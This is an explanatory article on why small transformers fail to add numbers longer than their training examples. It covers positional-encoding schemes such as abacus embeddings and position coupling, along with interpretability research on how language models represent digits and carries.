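# Positional encodings that let transformers add numbers longer than those they trained on, and what the models learn

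## How a transformer adds, and why longer numbers defeat it

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence of symbols and predicts the next one. Large language models are transformers with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Researchers also train very small transformers from scratch on a single task to see what kind of rule they learn from examples. Adding whole numbers is a popular task because a short program can generate as many sums as needed, each answer is either right or wrong, and the correct procedure can be written in one line.

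Small transformers can learn to add numbers of the lengths in their training data, but they usually fail on numbers even one digit longer. They lack length generalization, which is correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. Much of the difficulty comes from positional encoding, the information a transformer receives about each symbol's position. Two closely related schemes from 2024, abacus embeddings and position coupling, give the same position label to digits of equal place value, and small transformers that use them add numbers several times longer than those they trained on.

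### Schoolbook addition

Number the columns from the right, with 0 for the units. Let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the digits of the two operands in column $i$, $s_i$ the answer digit, and $c_i$ the carry that comes into the column. Schoolbook addition repeats one rule:

$$a_i + b_i + c_i = s_i + 10\,c_{i+1}, \qquad c_0 = 0$$

The left side is at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, so the carry is always 0 or 1. For 653 + 49, with a 0 in front of the 49 to fill the hundreds column, the rule runs like this:

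| Column $i$ | $a_i$ | $b_i$ | $c_i$ | Total | $s_i$ | $c_{i+1}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (units) | 3 | 9 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 (tens) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 (hundreds) | 6 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

The answer digits, read from the bottom row up, give 702. If the last carry had been 1, it would have become an extra leading digit.

The rule has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible inputs and doesn't depend on the length of the numbers. Longer numbers require more repetitions of the same step and put digits in different positions in the sequence. They also allow longer carry chains, in which one carry passes through a run of adjacent columns, as in 9999 + 1.

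### What the network does with a sum

A transformer works on tokens, the units into which text is split. In most addition experiments, each character is a token, so "653+49=" has seven tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and revises these vectors in a series of layers.

Each layer contains several attention heads. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and a causal mask excludes later tokens. The head converts the scores into weights that sum to 1 and returns the weighted average of the values, so the tokens with the highest scores contribute most. A small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately, and the next layer repeats these steps. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*,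 Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) used NanoGPT, a model with six layers, six heads and about 10.6 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. It appends the most probable one to the text and repeats the process until it produces a token that marks the end. It therefore writes an answer one digit at a time, and each digit becomes part of the input for the next.

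To produce $s_i$ this way, some attention head has to put its weight on $a_i$ and $b_i$ among all the other digits, and the network has to combine them with the carry. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) also divide the task into identifying the right operand digits and summing them. They consider summing easier, because it has finitely many possible inputs, and think the main obstacle to longer sums is identifying the right digits.

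### Which digit to write first

People write numbers with the most significant digit first, such as the 7 in 702, which is an awkward order for a network that writes from left to right. For example, 5555 + 4444 = 9999 but 5555 + 4445 = 10000, so changing the last digit of one operand can change every digit of the answer. A model that begins with the most significant digit must therefore work out every carry before it writes anything. Lee and colleagues state as a lemma that an algorithm that outputs the digits in decreasing order of significance needs access to all digits of both operands from the start.

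The reversed format removes the problem by putting the answer's least significant digit first, so that 653 + 49 = 702 becomes 653 + 49 = 207. Each answer digit now depends on two operand digits and the carry from the previous column. The carry isn't written out, but the model can infer it from digits already in the text. Lee and colleagues found that, on sums of up to three digits, accuracy in the ordinary format levelled off slightly above 85% even with 10,000 training examples. With reversed answers, the same network went from being unable to add to adding perfectly between 1,000 and 4,000 examples. Some later experiments reverse the operands as well as the answer.

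In the addition experiments of *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), models learned the most significant digit first and then each lower digit in turn. This is the reverse of schoolbook order, which starts at the lowest digit and carries upward.

A second change of format, zero-padding, adds leading zeros so that both operands have the same length and the answer is always one digit longer. The example becomes 653 + 049 = 0702, or 653 + 049 = 2070 with the answer reversed. Digits of the same column then appear in the same positions in every sum of a given length.

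### Counting an answer as correct

The usual measure is exact match, the share of problems in which every answer digit is correct. One wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, and on long numbers that is a severe standard. If a model gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets 100 digits right with probability $p^{100}$:

| Accuracy per digit | Exact match on 100 digits |
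|---|---|
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

Getting 99% exact match on 100-digit sums requires an error rate of roughly one digit in 10,000, if errors are independent. If they came in clusters, the same exact match would allow more wrong digits. Zhou and colleagues found that over 90% of the wrong answers to 100-digit sums had a single wrong digit, excluding two runs with accuracy near zero. The simple estimate is therefore not far off, and a model that gets nearly every digit right can still have a middling exact-match score on long numbers.

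### How a transformer receives position

Attention compares the contents of tokens, and by itself it is nearly insensitive to their order. A one-layer network with no positional information predicts the same first answer digit for "12+34=" and "21+34=", although the sums are 46 and 55, because the final equals sign has the same collection of tokens before it in both cases. In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) prove this for every such network and every reordering of the question. They calculate that the best exact-match accuracy such a network could reach is 6.2% on three-digit sums and 0.13% on five-digit sums.

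The oldest kind of positional encoding is absolute encoding. Each token gets a position ID, normally 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model adds the position vector for that ID to the token's own vector. The position vectors either come from a fixed formula of sines and cosines or are learned parameters, with one vector for each ID.

Relative encodings work inside the attention heads and use the distance between two tokens. Most of them add a number, the bias, to the score between the current token at position $t$ and an earlier token at position $u$. For longer sums an important member of this family is FIRE, from Li, You and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers*. In its simplest form the bias is

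$$b(t,u) = f\!\left(\frac{t-u}{t}\right)$$

where $f$ is a small learned network. The division keeps the input of $f$ between 0 and 1 however long the text becomes: looking back 10 tokens from position 40 and looking back 100 from position 400 both give 0.25. The full version takes logarithms, which sharpen the differences between nearby tokens. Up to a learned threshold position it also divides by a constant, and only beyond that by a quantity that grows with $t$.

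Rotary encoding, or RoPE, rotates the query and key vectors by angles proportional to their positions. When an attention head compares a query with a key, only the difference between the two angles matters, so their positions affect the score only through the distance between them. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, describe RoPE as the industry standard for large language models.

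A transformer can also work without any explicit positional encoding, an option called NoPE. With more than one layer, it can still get information about order from the causal mask, because the tenth token has nine tokens before it and the twentieth has nineteen. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that the first layer of such a model can recover absolute positions and that later layers can turn these into distances. For example, a head can recover position by attending equally to every token so far and reading a signal carried only by the start marker, which yields $1/t$ at position $t$. The difference in this value between neighboring positions shrinks quickly, from about 0.0024 between positions 20 and 21 to about 0.0001 between positions 100 and 101.

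### What goes wrong at an unseen length

Learned absolute encoding fails on longer numbers because they occupy positions whose vectors were never trained. In the padded format with all numbers reversed and no extra markers, a ten-digit sum takes up 10 + 1 + 10 + 1 + 11 = 33 tokens, and an eleven-digit sum takes up 36. If training stopped at ten digits, the vectors for positions 34 to 36 were never used or adjusted, so they still hold roughly the random numbers with which training began. At test time the model adds these vectors to those of the digits at the end of the answer, and the layers above were not trained to process the result. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) states that absolute embeddings not learned in training are unusable at test time.

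Encodings that follow a formula produce a value at position 34, but the network may never have had to interpret that value. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes RoPE's weakness at new lengths to this problem, since larger distances produce rotations that never occurred in training. In an experiment by Cho and colleagues, a 12-layer model with ordinary RoPE, trained on sums of up to 40 digits, failed immediately beyond that length. FIRE is designed to avoid out-of-range inputs, but its positions for neighbouring tokens get closer together as the text grows.

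NoPE has no untrained vectors either. Kazemnejad and colleagues tested it on ten tasks, most with training lengths up to 20 and test lengths up to 40, and found that it did as well as or better than every explicit encoding they tried (FIRE was not among them). But by Zhou and colleagues' count, that work extended addition to only 1.125 times the training length. In ordinary language modelling, *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) reports that a NoPE model with 1.1 billion parameters also got worse beyond its training length, though less so than a comparable RoPE model.

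Unfamiliar positions cannot be the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues trained NanoGPT on reversed sums of one-digit and three-digit numbers, leaving out two-digit numbers. The network could not add four-digit numbers or two-digit numbers. Every position in a two-digit sum had occurred in training, because three-digit sums are longer, but its arrangement of columns had not.

In the padded, fully reversed format, when the model is about to write $s_i$ in a sum of $n$-digit numbers, $b_i$ lies $n$ tokens back and $a_i$ lies $2n+1$ tokens back, whatever the column. The right distances are therefore 10 and 21 for ten-digit numbers, and 11 and 23 for eleven-digit numbers. Training on up to ten digits includes many tokens 11 and 23 places apart, but the digit needed from the second operand is never more than 10 tokens back, and the one from the first is never more than 21. A model that kept using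 the ten-digit distances on eleven-digit numbers would read a digit one column off in the second operand and two columns off in the first. Zhou and colleagues saw similar errors in models trained on ten-digit sums, which often added digits adjacent to the correct ones when they attempted eleven digits.

Nevermann and Gros tested the effect of distance separately, using copying instead of addition. Their models had to reproduce ten tokens after a delay, always within a text of 256 tokens, so no position was new. They trained the models on delays of 15 to 25. RoPE, NoPE and a third encoding all reached high accuracy within that range, but accuracy fell outside it, most sharply for RoPE and least for NoPE.

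*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) shows that a model can fail on a longer layout for reasons that have little to do with the digit rule. A one-layer model with learned absolute positions trained on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which together contain all 200 cases of the rule, and reached 92.0% exact match. Shintani then wrote the same sums in a three-digit layout, so that 49+07=056 became 049+007=0056, and exact match fell to 0.08%. Including the wider layout in training raised it to 44%. The model is extremely small, with vectors of 16 numbers, and larger ones may be less brittle.

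Training every position vector is not enough either. Cho and colleagues started each training example at a random position ID so that the higher IDs also received updates, but their models still did not generalize well to longer sums. All the vectors had been trained, but they did not mark which digits shared a column.

Lee and colleagues concluded from their failed experiments that the network had learned a mapping tied to the digit lengths it trained on, not a flexible algorithm. They also trained it to write out each step when adding numbers of up to three digits. Given 8465 + 3541, it copied the numbers as 846 and 351, dropping a digit from each, and then added those correctly.

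## What separates an algorithm from a set of heuristics

Lee and colleagues' conclusion rests on the difference between an algorithm and a set of heuristics. An algorithm, such as schoolbook addition, is one finite procedure that gives the correct answer for inputs of every length. A heuristic is a rule that gives correct answers on a limited range of inputs and is not guaranteed to work outside it. For example, the rule "two numbers between 100 and 150 have a sum between 200 and 300" is true, but it only narrows down the answer and does not apply to larger numbers.

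A large collection of such rules can still add small numbers very well. The best evidence that trained networks sometimes work this way comes from large language models.

### Neurons that respond to number patterns

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four general-purpose models that learned arithmetic from ordinary training text: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. These models encode each number as a single token, up to about 1,000 in Llama 3, so "226-68=" has four tokens and the model has to produce 158 in one step. The problems used all four basic operations, with operands from 0 to 300.

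The researchers used activation patching to find the components that matter. They ran a model on one problem, such as 226 − 68, but replaced the output of one component with its output on another problem, such as 21 + 17. If this shifted probability from 158 towards 38, the component mattered. In the smaller Llama model, six attention heads were enough for addition. Some of them copy the operands and the operator to the final token, where the feed-forward networks of the later layers produce the answer. In each of those layers, about 200 neurons (1.5% of the total) did most of the computation.

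A neuron produces one number, its activation. When the activation is high, the neuron adds a fixed vector to the token's vector, which can raise the scores of particular answers. Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activations against the two operands and found recognizable patterns:

| Pattern | What makes the neuron active | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the answer lies in an interval | Answer between 240 and 270 |
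| Remainder | An operand or the answer leaves a certain remainder | First operand leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digits | An operand or the answer has certain digits in certain places | Answer has a 6 in the tens place |
| Equal operands | The two operands are the same | 150 − 150, where the neuron favours 0 |
| Several answers (division only) | The answer belongs to a small set | Answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

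A few patterns together can determine a sum, though no single one can. For 123 + 131, suppose one neuron responds to answers between 240 and 270, another to answers with a 5 in the tens place, a third to answers that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, and a fourth to even answers. Each neuron raises the scores of many numbers, but 254 is the only number that all four raise. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

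They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one pattern, though the matching was fairly loose, since a neuron counted if a little over 60% of its strongest cases fit the pattern. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The attention heads and feed-forward layers they had identified had a faithfulness of 0.96, averaged over the four operations. This figure compares how strongly the model favours the correct answer with and without its other components, so it doesn't mean that 96% of the answers were right.

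In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) extended the finding to other problem formats. They gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, word problems and Python code, and found a compact set of neurons that mattered in all three. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, copying the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one repaired over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. This is good evidence about where the answer forms but weaker evidence about how, because the copied activations came from a run that had already found the right answer.

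### Are the patterns parts of a digit-by-digit procedure?

Several of these patterns depend on only one digit of the answer. An even answer has an even units digit, and an answer between 900 and 999 has a 9 in the hundreds place. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) therefore suggest in *Modular Arithmetic* that heuristic neurons may be parts of circuits, where each circuit is a group of neurons that handles one digit of the answer.

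They searched Llama 3 and another model, Olmo 2 7B, for neurons whose activations depended on the digits in one place. The groups for units, tens and hundreds were largely separate. The researchers then swapped a group's activations between two sums. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773, so moving the units group from the second sum to the first should give 573. In the smaller Llama model, swaps produced exactly the predicted answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the larger Llama model, the rates were between 15% and 33.5%. The groups clearly influence their own digits, but their control is far from complete. They are also large, and about 60% of the neurons in a layer of the smaller model belong to one of them.

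There is less evidence linking heuristics to digit circuits. It comes from a small exploratory analysis of the neurons most sensitive to each digit. The hundreds group included a neuron for answers from 900 to 999, and the units group included one for even answers. Some of the patterns Nikankin and colleagues list, such as remainders on division by 7 and 13, fit less easily because they depend on all the digits of a number together.

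The larger gap concerns carries, which Baeumel and colleagues left out of their main experiments. Only 55 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9 or less, so if the digits are random, only about 17% of three-column sums involve no carry. In a supplementary experiment, the researchers moved the units group from 347 + 415 into 347 + 231. Since 7 + 5 is 12, a procedure that passed on the carry would give 582. The swap mostly favoured 572, with the new units digit and an unchanged tens digit. Baeumel and colleagues infer that a separate mechanism probably handles carries, so they have found something like the columns of schoolbook addition but not the carrying that connects them.

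A third account gives remainders a larger role. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues in which Llama-3.1-8B uses a single base-10 mechanism for several addition-like tasks, including calculations with months, weekdays and clock times. The mechanism represents numbers on circles with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. A number's position on the circle with period 10 gives its units digit, so remainder neurons and digit neurons could both reflect the same representation.

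These findings may depend on how a model splits numbers into tokens. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models with one token per digit might lead to different conclusions. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) gives a reason, based on models trained on addition from scratch. When the answer takes several tokens, the model has to compute each one as a sum modulo 1,000, which is a well-defined subproblem. When the answer is a single token, the model can use several strategies, and the representations it learns vary with the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Baeumel and colleagues also examined Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit at a time. It had a large group of neurons for the digit it was about to write and a smaller, short-lived group for the next digit, which may check for a carry. Small transformers trained on addition usually write one digit at a time too, so the bag-of-heuristics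 finding may not apply to them.

### Three tests

Patterns in neurons don't decide the matter by themselves, since a heuristic-looking neuron could be part of a larger procedure. Three tests bear more directly on whether a network runs an algorithm for addition:

1. Coverage: the network is correct on every kind of input at every length it can represent.
2. Uniformity: it applies the same rule at every column.
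3. Intervention: it has an internal quantity, such as the carry, and altering that quantity changes the answer as the rule predicts.

Llama 3 8B fails on coverage because it got only 97% of additions right for operands up to 300 in Nikankin and colleagues' experiments. Even a perfect score would have been weak evidence of an algorithm, since a table could list the sums of all million pairs of numbers below 1,000. With longer numbers, nobody can test every pair, and a random sample contains few long carry chains, so a rule that works out each carry from only the previous few columns can score almost perfectly.

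Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, raise a more general objection, taken from the philosopher Saul Kripke. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit addition, but they fit "quus" equally well. Quus is a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Nothing in the person's past answers determines whether they should answer 125 or 5 to 68 + 57. By the same reasoning, a perfect record up to 200 digits fits addition and also fits any function that differs from it only beyond 200 digits. Testing up to 300 digits doesn't resolve the objection, because the record is still finite.

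Behaviour alone can't answer the objection. The same objection applies to people and pocket calculators, but an engineer can open a calculator and inspect its circuits. A network that computed quus would need some part that responds differently once a number reaches 57, and researchers can look for it. A sceptic could reinterpret the wiring too, but the other two tests at least add a different kind of evidence.

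To test whether a network treats every column alike, an experimenter can give different columns the same two digits and the same incoming carry, then compare the answer digits. A network can pass this test with a wrong rule. If it dropped every carry, it would treat all columns alike but get only 17% of random three-column sums right. A network could also pass by holding a separate copy of the rule for each column. The digit groups in Llama 3 might work this way, but nothing would then supply a copy for a new column. Length generalization is much easier to explain if the same parts of the network serve every column. A transformer that writes one digit at a time uses the same weights for each digit, but its positional encoding can still make it treat columns differently.

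To pass the intervention test, a model's output must change to the specific answer the rule predicts. In 653 + 49 = 702, the carry into the tens column is 1. Suppose an experimenter sets it to 0 and leaves everything else alone. The tens digit should become 9, and since that column no longer produces a carry, the hundreds digit should become 6, giving 692.

Finding a carry inside a network is easier than showing that the network uses it. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) used linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a quantity from a model's activations. The paper cautions that a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses that quantity or follows a carry procedure. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found that probes could read the carries in Olmo-3-7B, then swapped carry information between pairs of problems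 where the swap should change only one answer digit. A method that learns which part of the activations to swap produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 cases in the finished model, and in 1.6% at an earlier stage of its training. Replacing whole activations never produced it. Dalton knows of no earlier work on language models that changed the answer digits correctly and also updated the carry. The model may still have a usable carry, since Dalton may have looked for it in the wrong place or in the wrong form.

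A successful intervention can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained an intervention on Llama 3.1 8B that appeared to control the carry in two-digit sums. Given 27 + 64, it could remove the carry and change the answer from 91 to 81, as the rule requires. But it worked by linking two directions in the model's activations that the model didn't seem to connect. One direction separated sums with a carry from sums without, and the other shifted the output by ten. Removing both lowered accuracy on two-digit addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, although other parts of the model may have compensated. The same technique could also make the carry signal shift answers by amounts other than ten, which doesn't follow from any rule of addition. An intervention that produces the right answer therefore needs a second experiment showing that sums with carries fail when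 the carry signal is removed.

The test also depends on looking for the right quantity. A network may not store a carry for long if it recomputes each one from digits it has already written, as in the rule proposed for position-coupled models. In that case, the experimenter can change a written digit instead. Suppose the 0 in the reversed answer 207 is changed to a 9 before the model continues. The input digits in that position, 5 and 4, add up to 9, which implies that no carry came in and none goes out, so the next digit should be 6 instead of 7.

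### Hard cases

A network can rely on memorization and still run an algorithm. Suppose it has memorized the answer digit and outgoing carry for all 200 combinations of two digits and an incoming carry, and applies this table column by column. It passes all three tests, and people who learned their single-digit sums by heart add in much the same way. A table of whole sums, by contrast, would need $10^{200}$ entries for 100-digit numbers and would contain nothing about 101-digit numbers.

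Nikankin and colleagues ask whether models use robust algorithms or memorized training data, and place the bag of heuristics somewhere in between. The 200-entry table suggests a different dividing line. A network that worked out each column with a jumble of range and remainder neurons could still be running an algorithm, as long as the jumble gave the right result in all 200 cases and the network reused it for every column with the correct carry. An experimenter can check all 200 cases. The procedure is general because of the part that finds the next column, passes on the carry and stops at the end.

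A network that adds correctly up to 200 digits but has no position vector for the 201st fails abruptly on longer numbers. That failure alone doesn't show that the network hasn't learned the rule, although Barman and colleagues treat a sudden collapse as a sign of this. They would expect a system that had learned the rule to extend naturally, or to degrade gradually as memory and precision run out. But a calculator with an eight-digit display also fails abruptly on longer numbers, because of its display. The coverage test therefore stops at the lengths a network can represent.

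The restriction could be abused, however, because a table of three-digit sums would also pass if it could represent only three digits. The strength of the evidence depends on how much of the representable range the training data covered. A network that trained on 30 digits and adds correctly at 200 has shown considerable extension, whereas one that trained on every length up to 200 has shown none. To test whether the missing vector is to blame, researchers can freeze the rest of the network and train only the new position vectors. If the network then adds 201-digit numbers, including kinds of sum absent from this extra training, it already had the rule.

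Strictly speaking, a person who adds correctly but sometimes slips fails on coverage, yet few people would deny that they know how to add. Their slips are scattered, and they can usually find and correct them on a second try. Scattered errors make accuracy decline smoothly as sums get longer. If exact match is 90% on 100-digit sums, it should still be about 81% on 200-digit sums. A fall from 90% at 100 digits to nearly zero at 110 needs another explanation. By this standard, the errors that Zhou and colleagues found on 100-digit sums, most of them in a single digit, look more like slips than like a missing rule.

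The comparison with a person is limited, because a network that always writes its most probable digit will normally repeat the same mistake whenever it sees the same sum. Strictly speaking, it computes a function that differs from addition on certain fixed inputs. Barman and colleagues note a related difference, that other people continue to correct a speaker, while a model under test faces a fixed set of judgments. A network's error can be called a slip if the network used the right rule but briefly read a neighbouring digit. If the errors cluster wherever a carry has to travel more than a few columns, the network is probably following a different rule.

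## How the schemes tell the model which digits line up

The input to an ordinary transformer doesn't show which digits of the operands and the answer have the same place value. A network that has learned to match these digits in ten-digit numbers often gets them wrong in eleven-digit numbers. In the schemes below, a short program outside the network gives digits with the same place value the same label, so matching them, a task called digit alignment, becomes a search for equal labels.

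The table shows 653 + 49 = 702 under four schemes, with ordinary numbering for comparison. Randomized positions don't mark which digits share a column, but the later schemes build on them.

| Scheme | | First operand | + | Second operand | = | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary numbering | Tokens | 6 5 3 | + | 0 4 9 | = | 2 0 7 0 |
| | IDs | 1 2 3 | 4 | 5 6 7 | 8 | 9 10 11 12 |
| Index hints | Tokens | a 0 b 6 c 5 d 3 | + | a 0 b 0 c 4 d 9 | = | d 2 c 0 b 7 a 0 |
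| | IDs | 1 to 8 | 9 | 10 to 17 | 18 | 19 to 26 |
| Randomized positions (one possible draw) | Tokens | 6 5 3 | + | 0 4 9 | = | 2 0 7 0 |
| | IDs | 61 204 377 | 590 | 613 842 1015 | 1102 | 1388 1521 1770 1946 |
| Abacus embeddings (start at 6) | Tokens | 3 5 6 | + | 9 4 | = | 2 0 7 |
| | IDs | 6 7 8 | 0 | 6 7 | 0 | 6 7 8 |
| Position coupling (operands start at 6) | Tokens | 6 5 3 | + | 0 4 9 | = | 2 0 7 0 |
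| | IDs | 6 7 8 | 9 | 6 7 8 | 9 | 8 7 6 5 |

### Index hints

Index hints put the labels in the text itself. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues placed a marker token before every digit. The markers come from a fixed, ordered list, and digits in the same column get the same marker. In the table, c marks the tens, so the 5, the 4 and the answer's 0 each follow a c. Because the answer is reversed, its markers run backwards from d to a.

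Once the model has written the c in the answer, it can look for the earlier c's and read the digit after each one. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues describe a similar lookup in a copying task, where an attention head called an induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and returns the token after it. Even simple transformers learn induction heads reliably. With hints, the model only has to step from one marker to the next, rather than do arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the question and counting from there. Zhou and colleagues argue that position vectors that support such arithmetic over 20 tokens will probably not support it over 50.

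The hints make the text much longer. The example has 12 tokens in the ordinary padded form and 26 with hints, partly because this version also pads each operand with an extra zero. Cho and colleagues point out that doubling the length can quadruple training time and memory, since attention compares every token with all earlier ones. The model must also connect each hint to the digit beside it and write the hints in the answer. If it writes the wrong hint, its next lookup goes to the wrong column.

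In training, the list of markers starts at a random point, so the same sum might use p, q, r and s instead of a, b, c and d. This lets every marker appear even when all the training sums are short.

### Randomized positions

*Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for addressing the problem of untrained positions. For a text of $n$ tokens, the method draws $n$ different whole numbers between 1 and a maximum $L$, sorts them, and assigns them to the tokens in order. It draws new numbers for every training batch, the group of examples processed between two parameter updates, and still draws at random during testing. In the experiments, training texts had up to 40 tokens, test texts had up to 500, and $L$ was 2,048.

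The method works with most kinds of positional encoding. Absolute and rotary encodings use the drawn numbers in place of the usual 1, 2, 3, and relative encodings use the differences between them. Over many batches the network trains on positions from the whole range, so a long test text contains few positions that are new to it.

The randomly drawn position numbers preserve the order of the tokens but not the distances between them. In a 12-token sum, neighbouring tokens are about 158 positions apart on average, and the gap varies between pairs and between draws. A network therefore can't learn to look a fixed number of positions back, and the numbers contain no information about columns. On binary addition, the best randomized encoding reached 64.5% accuracy on sums longer than those in training, compared with 50% for guessing. The same method completely solved some other tasks, such as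 finding a missing symbol in a repeated string, but addition required more than familiar positions.

### Abacus embeddings

McLeish and colleagues adopted the idea of random positions but kept the position IDs consecutive and used them to mark columns. They write all three numbers in reverse, without padding, and count the digits from the start of each number. Each number begins with its units digit, so digits with the same count have the same place value. If the numbers were in normal order, the 6 of 653 and the 4 of 49 would have the same count even though they belong to different columns.

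With columns numbered from 0 for the units, as before, the digit in column $i$ gets the position ID

$$\text{ID} = \beta + i$$

In training, the program draws the starting index $\beta$ at random from 1 to $k$, where $k$ is 100 by default. All the numbers in a batch share the same $\beta$, which keeps the operands and the answer aligned. At test time $\beta$ is always 1. Each ID selects a learned vector, as in absolute encoding. The plus and equals signs get ID 0.

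Consecutive IDs matter because carries move between neighbouring columns. In the table, the tens digits have ID 7 and the hundreds digits have ID 8. If the count had started at 60, their IDs would be 61 and 62, still one apart. With randomized positions, the difference between neighbouring columns' IDs would vary.

The IDs don't distinguish the two operands, since the units digits 3 and 9 both have ID 6. This doesn't matter in addition, because 3 + 9 equals 9 + 3. In most of the experiments, the model can get the order of the numbers only from the causal mask, as in NoPE. In others, McLeish and colleagues combined abacus embeddings with FIRE or rotary encoding. The labelling program only needs to recognize numbers, so it could run on any text in which each digit is a separate token and all numbers are reversed. The researchers suggest adding the scheme to general-purpose language models this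 way, though they did not train on natural language.

### Position coupling

Cho and colleagues developed a nearly identical scheme at about the same time. They keep the operands in normal order and reverse only the answer. This leaves the units digits at the end of each operand, so counting from the start lines up the digits correctly only if both operands have the same length, which zero-padding ensures.

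The IDs rise through the first operand to the plus sign, start again at the second operand and rise to the equals sign, and then fall through the reversed answer. For operands padded to $\ell$ digits, with $s$ as the lowest ID in the sum, the rule is:

| Token | ID | In the example ($s = 5$, $\ell = 3$) |
|---|---|---|
| Digit in column $i$, in any of the three numbers | $s + \ell - i$ | Units 8, tens 7, hundreds 6 |
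| Extra leading digit of the answer | $s$ | 5 |
| Plus and equals signs | $s + \ell + 1$ | 9 |
| Start and end markers | 0 | 0 |

The sum's extra leading digit holds any final carry. The operands have no matching digit, so it gets the next free ID below theirs.

The equals sign has an ID one above that of the units digits, so the operand digits the model needs next always have an ID one lower than the latest token's. For example, if the equals sign has ID 9, the model needs the operand digits with ID 8 to write the units digit of the answer. That answer digit also has ID 8, so the model then needs the operand digits with ID 7 to write the tens digit. In abacus embeddings, the operand digits needed next have an ID one higher than the latest token's, but this rule fails for the first answer digit because the equals sign has ID 0. The model needs another way to recognize the units digits there,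 for instance as the digits with the lowest nonzero ID.

Cho and colleagues chose not to group the plus sign with the second operand, one place before its first digit. The plus sign would then have had ID 5, the same as the extra leading digit of the answer, and they wanted to avoid this meaningless link.

Position coupling can be used for tasks other than addition. For each task, a person decides which tokens correspond and gives them the same position ID. In string copying, for example, each symbol gets the same ID as its copy. This makes position coupling more flexible than counting digits, but the person must already know how the task is structured.

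### Why the count starts at a random number

If the abacus count always started at 1, training on sums of up to 20 digits would leave every vector beyond ID 21 untrained. With a random start, the digits in 653 + 49 can occupy IDs 100 to 102, so short sums train vectors that are needed at test time only for very long numbers.

The random start also breaks the link between an ID and a particular place value. A model trained with the tens digits always at ID 2 could learn a special rule for that ID. If ID 50 sometimes marks the units and sometimes the hundreds, the model does better by relying on which IDs are equal and which are neighbours.

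Neither effect replaces the shared labels. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues trained all their ordinary position vectors by filling each training text with several independent problems and shifting the text by a random amount. Their models still could not add longer numbers without index hints. Cho and colleagues got a similar result when they combined a random start with ordinary numbering.

If the training operands have at most 20 digits, two digits in the same example never have IDs more than 20 apart. In a 100-digit sum, they can be 99 or more apart. When the model looks for the digits with ID 50, it must ignore those with ID 100. Training has adjusted both vectors, but never in the same example, so it hasn't directly tested whether they interfere with each other. Randomized positions reduce this weakness because each training text contains IDs from all over the range, but they lose the fixed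 step between neighbouring columns.

### The longest sum the trained vectors allow

The highest trained ID limits the length of the sums a model can add. For abacus embeddings, the limit follows from the starting index and the training length. If the operands have up to $n$ digits and the count starts at $k$ or below, the highest ID on an operand digit is

$$k + n - 1$$

An extra digit in the answer raises the highest ID by one. At test time the count starts at 1, so adding $N$-digit numbers uses IDs up to $N$, or $N + 1$ if the answer has an extra digit. The longest sum for which every vector has had some training therefore has $k + n - 1$ digits.

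With the default $k$ of 100 and 20-digit operands, the limit is 119 digits. The results that McLeish and colleagues report for their longest sums match this formula closely:

| Longest training operand ($n$) | Largest starting index ($k$) | Limit ($k + n - 1$) | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 digits | 101 | 120 | Accurate up to 120 digits |
| 30 digits | 175 | 204 | Up to 6.8 times the training length, or 204 digits |
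| 40 digits | 175 | 214 | Trouble with the largest IDs, such as 214 |

The researchers also varied $k$ from 25 to 100 with 20-digit training data, and models trained with a larger $k$ could add longer numbers. The familiar description of these models as extending addition "six times" therefore depends partly on their choice of $k$. That figure is a lower bound on how far the rest of the network could go, because a larger $k$ might have allowed longer sums.

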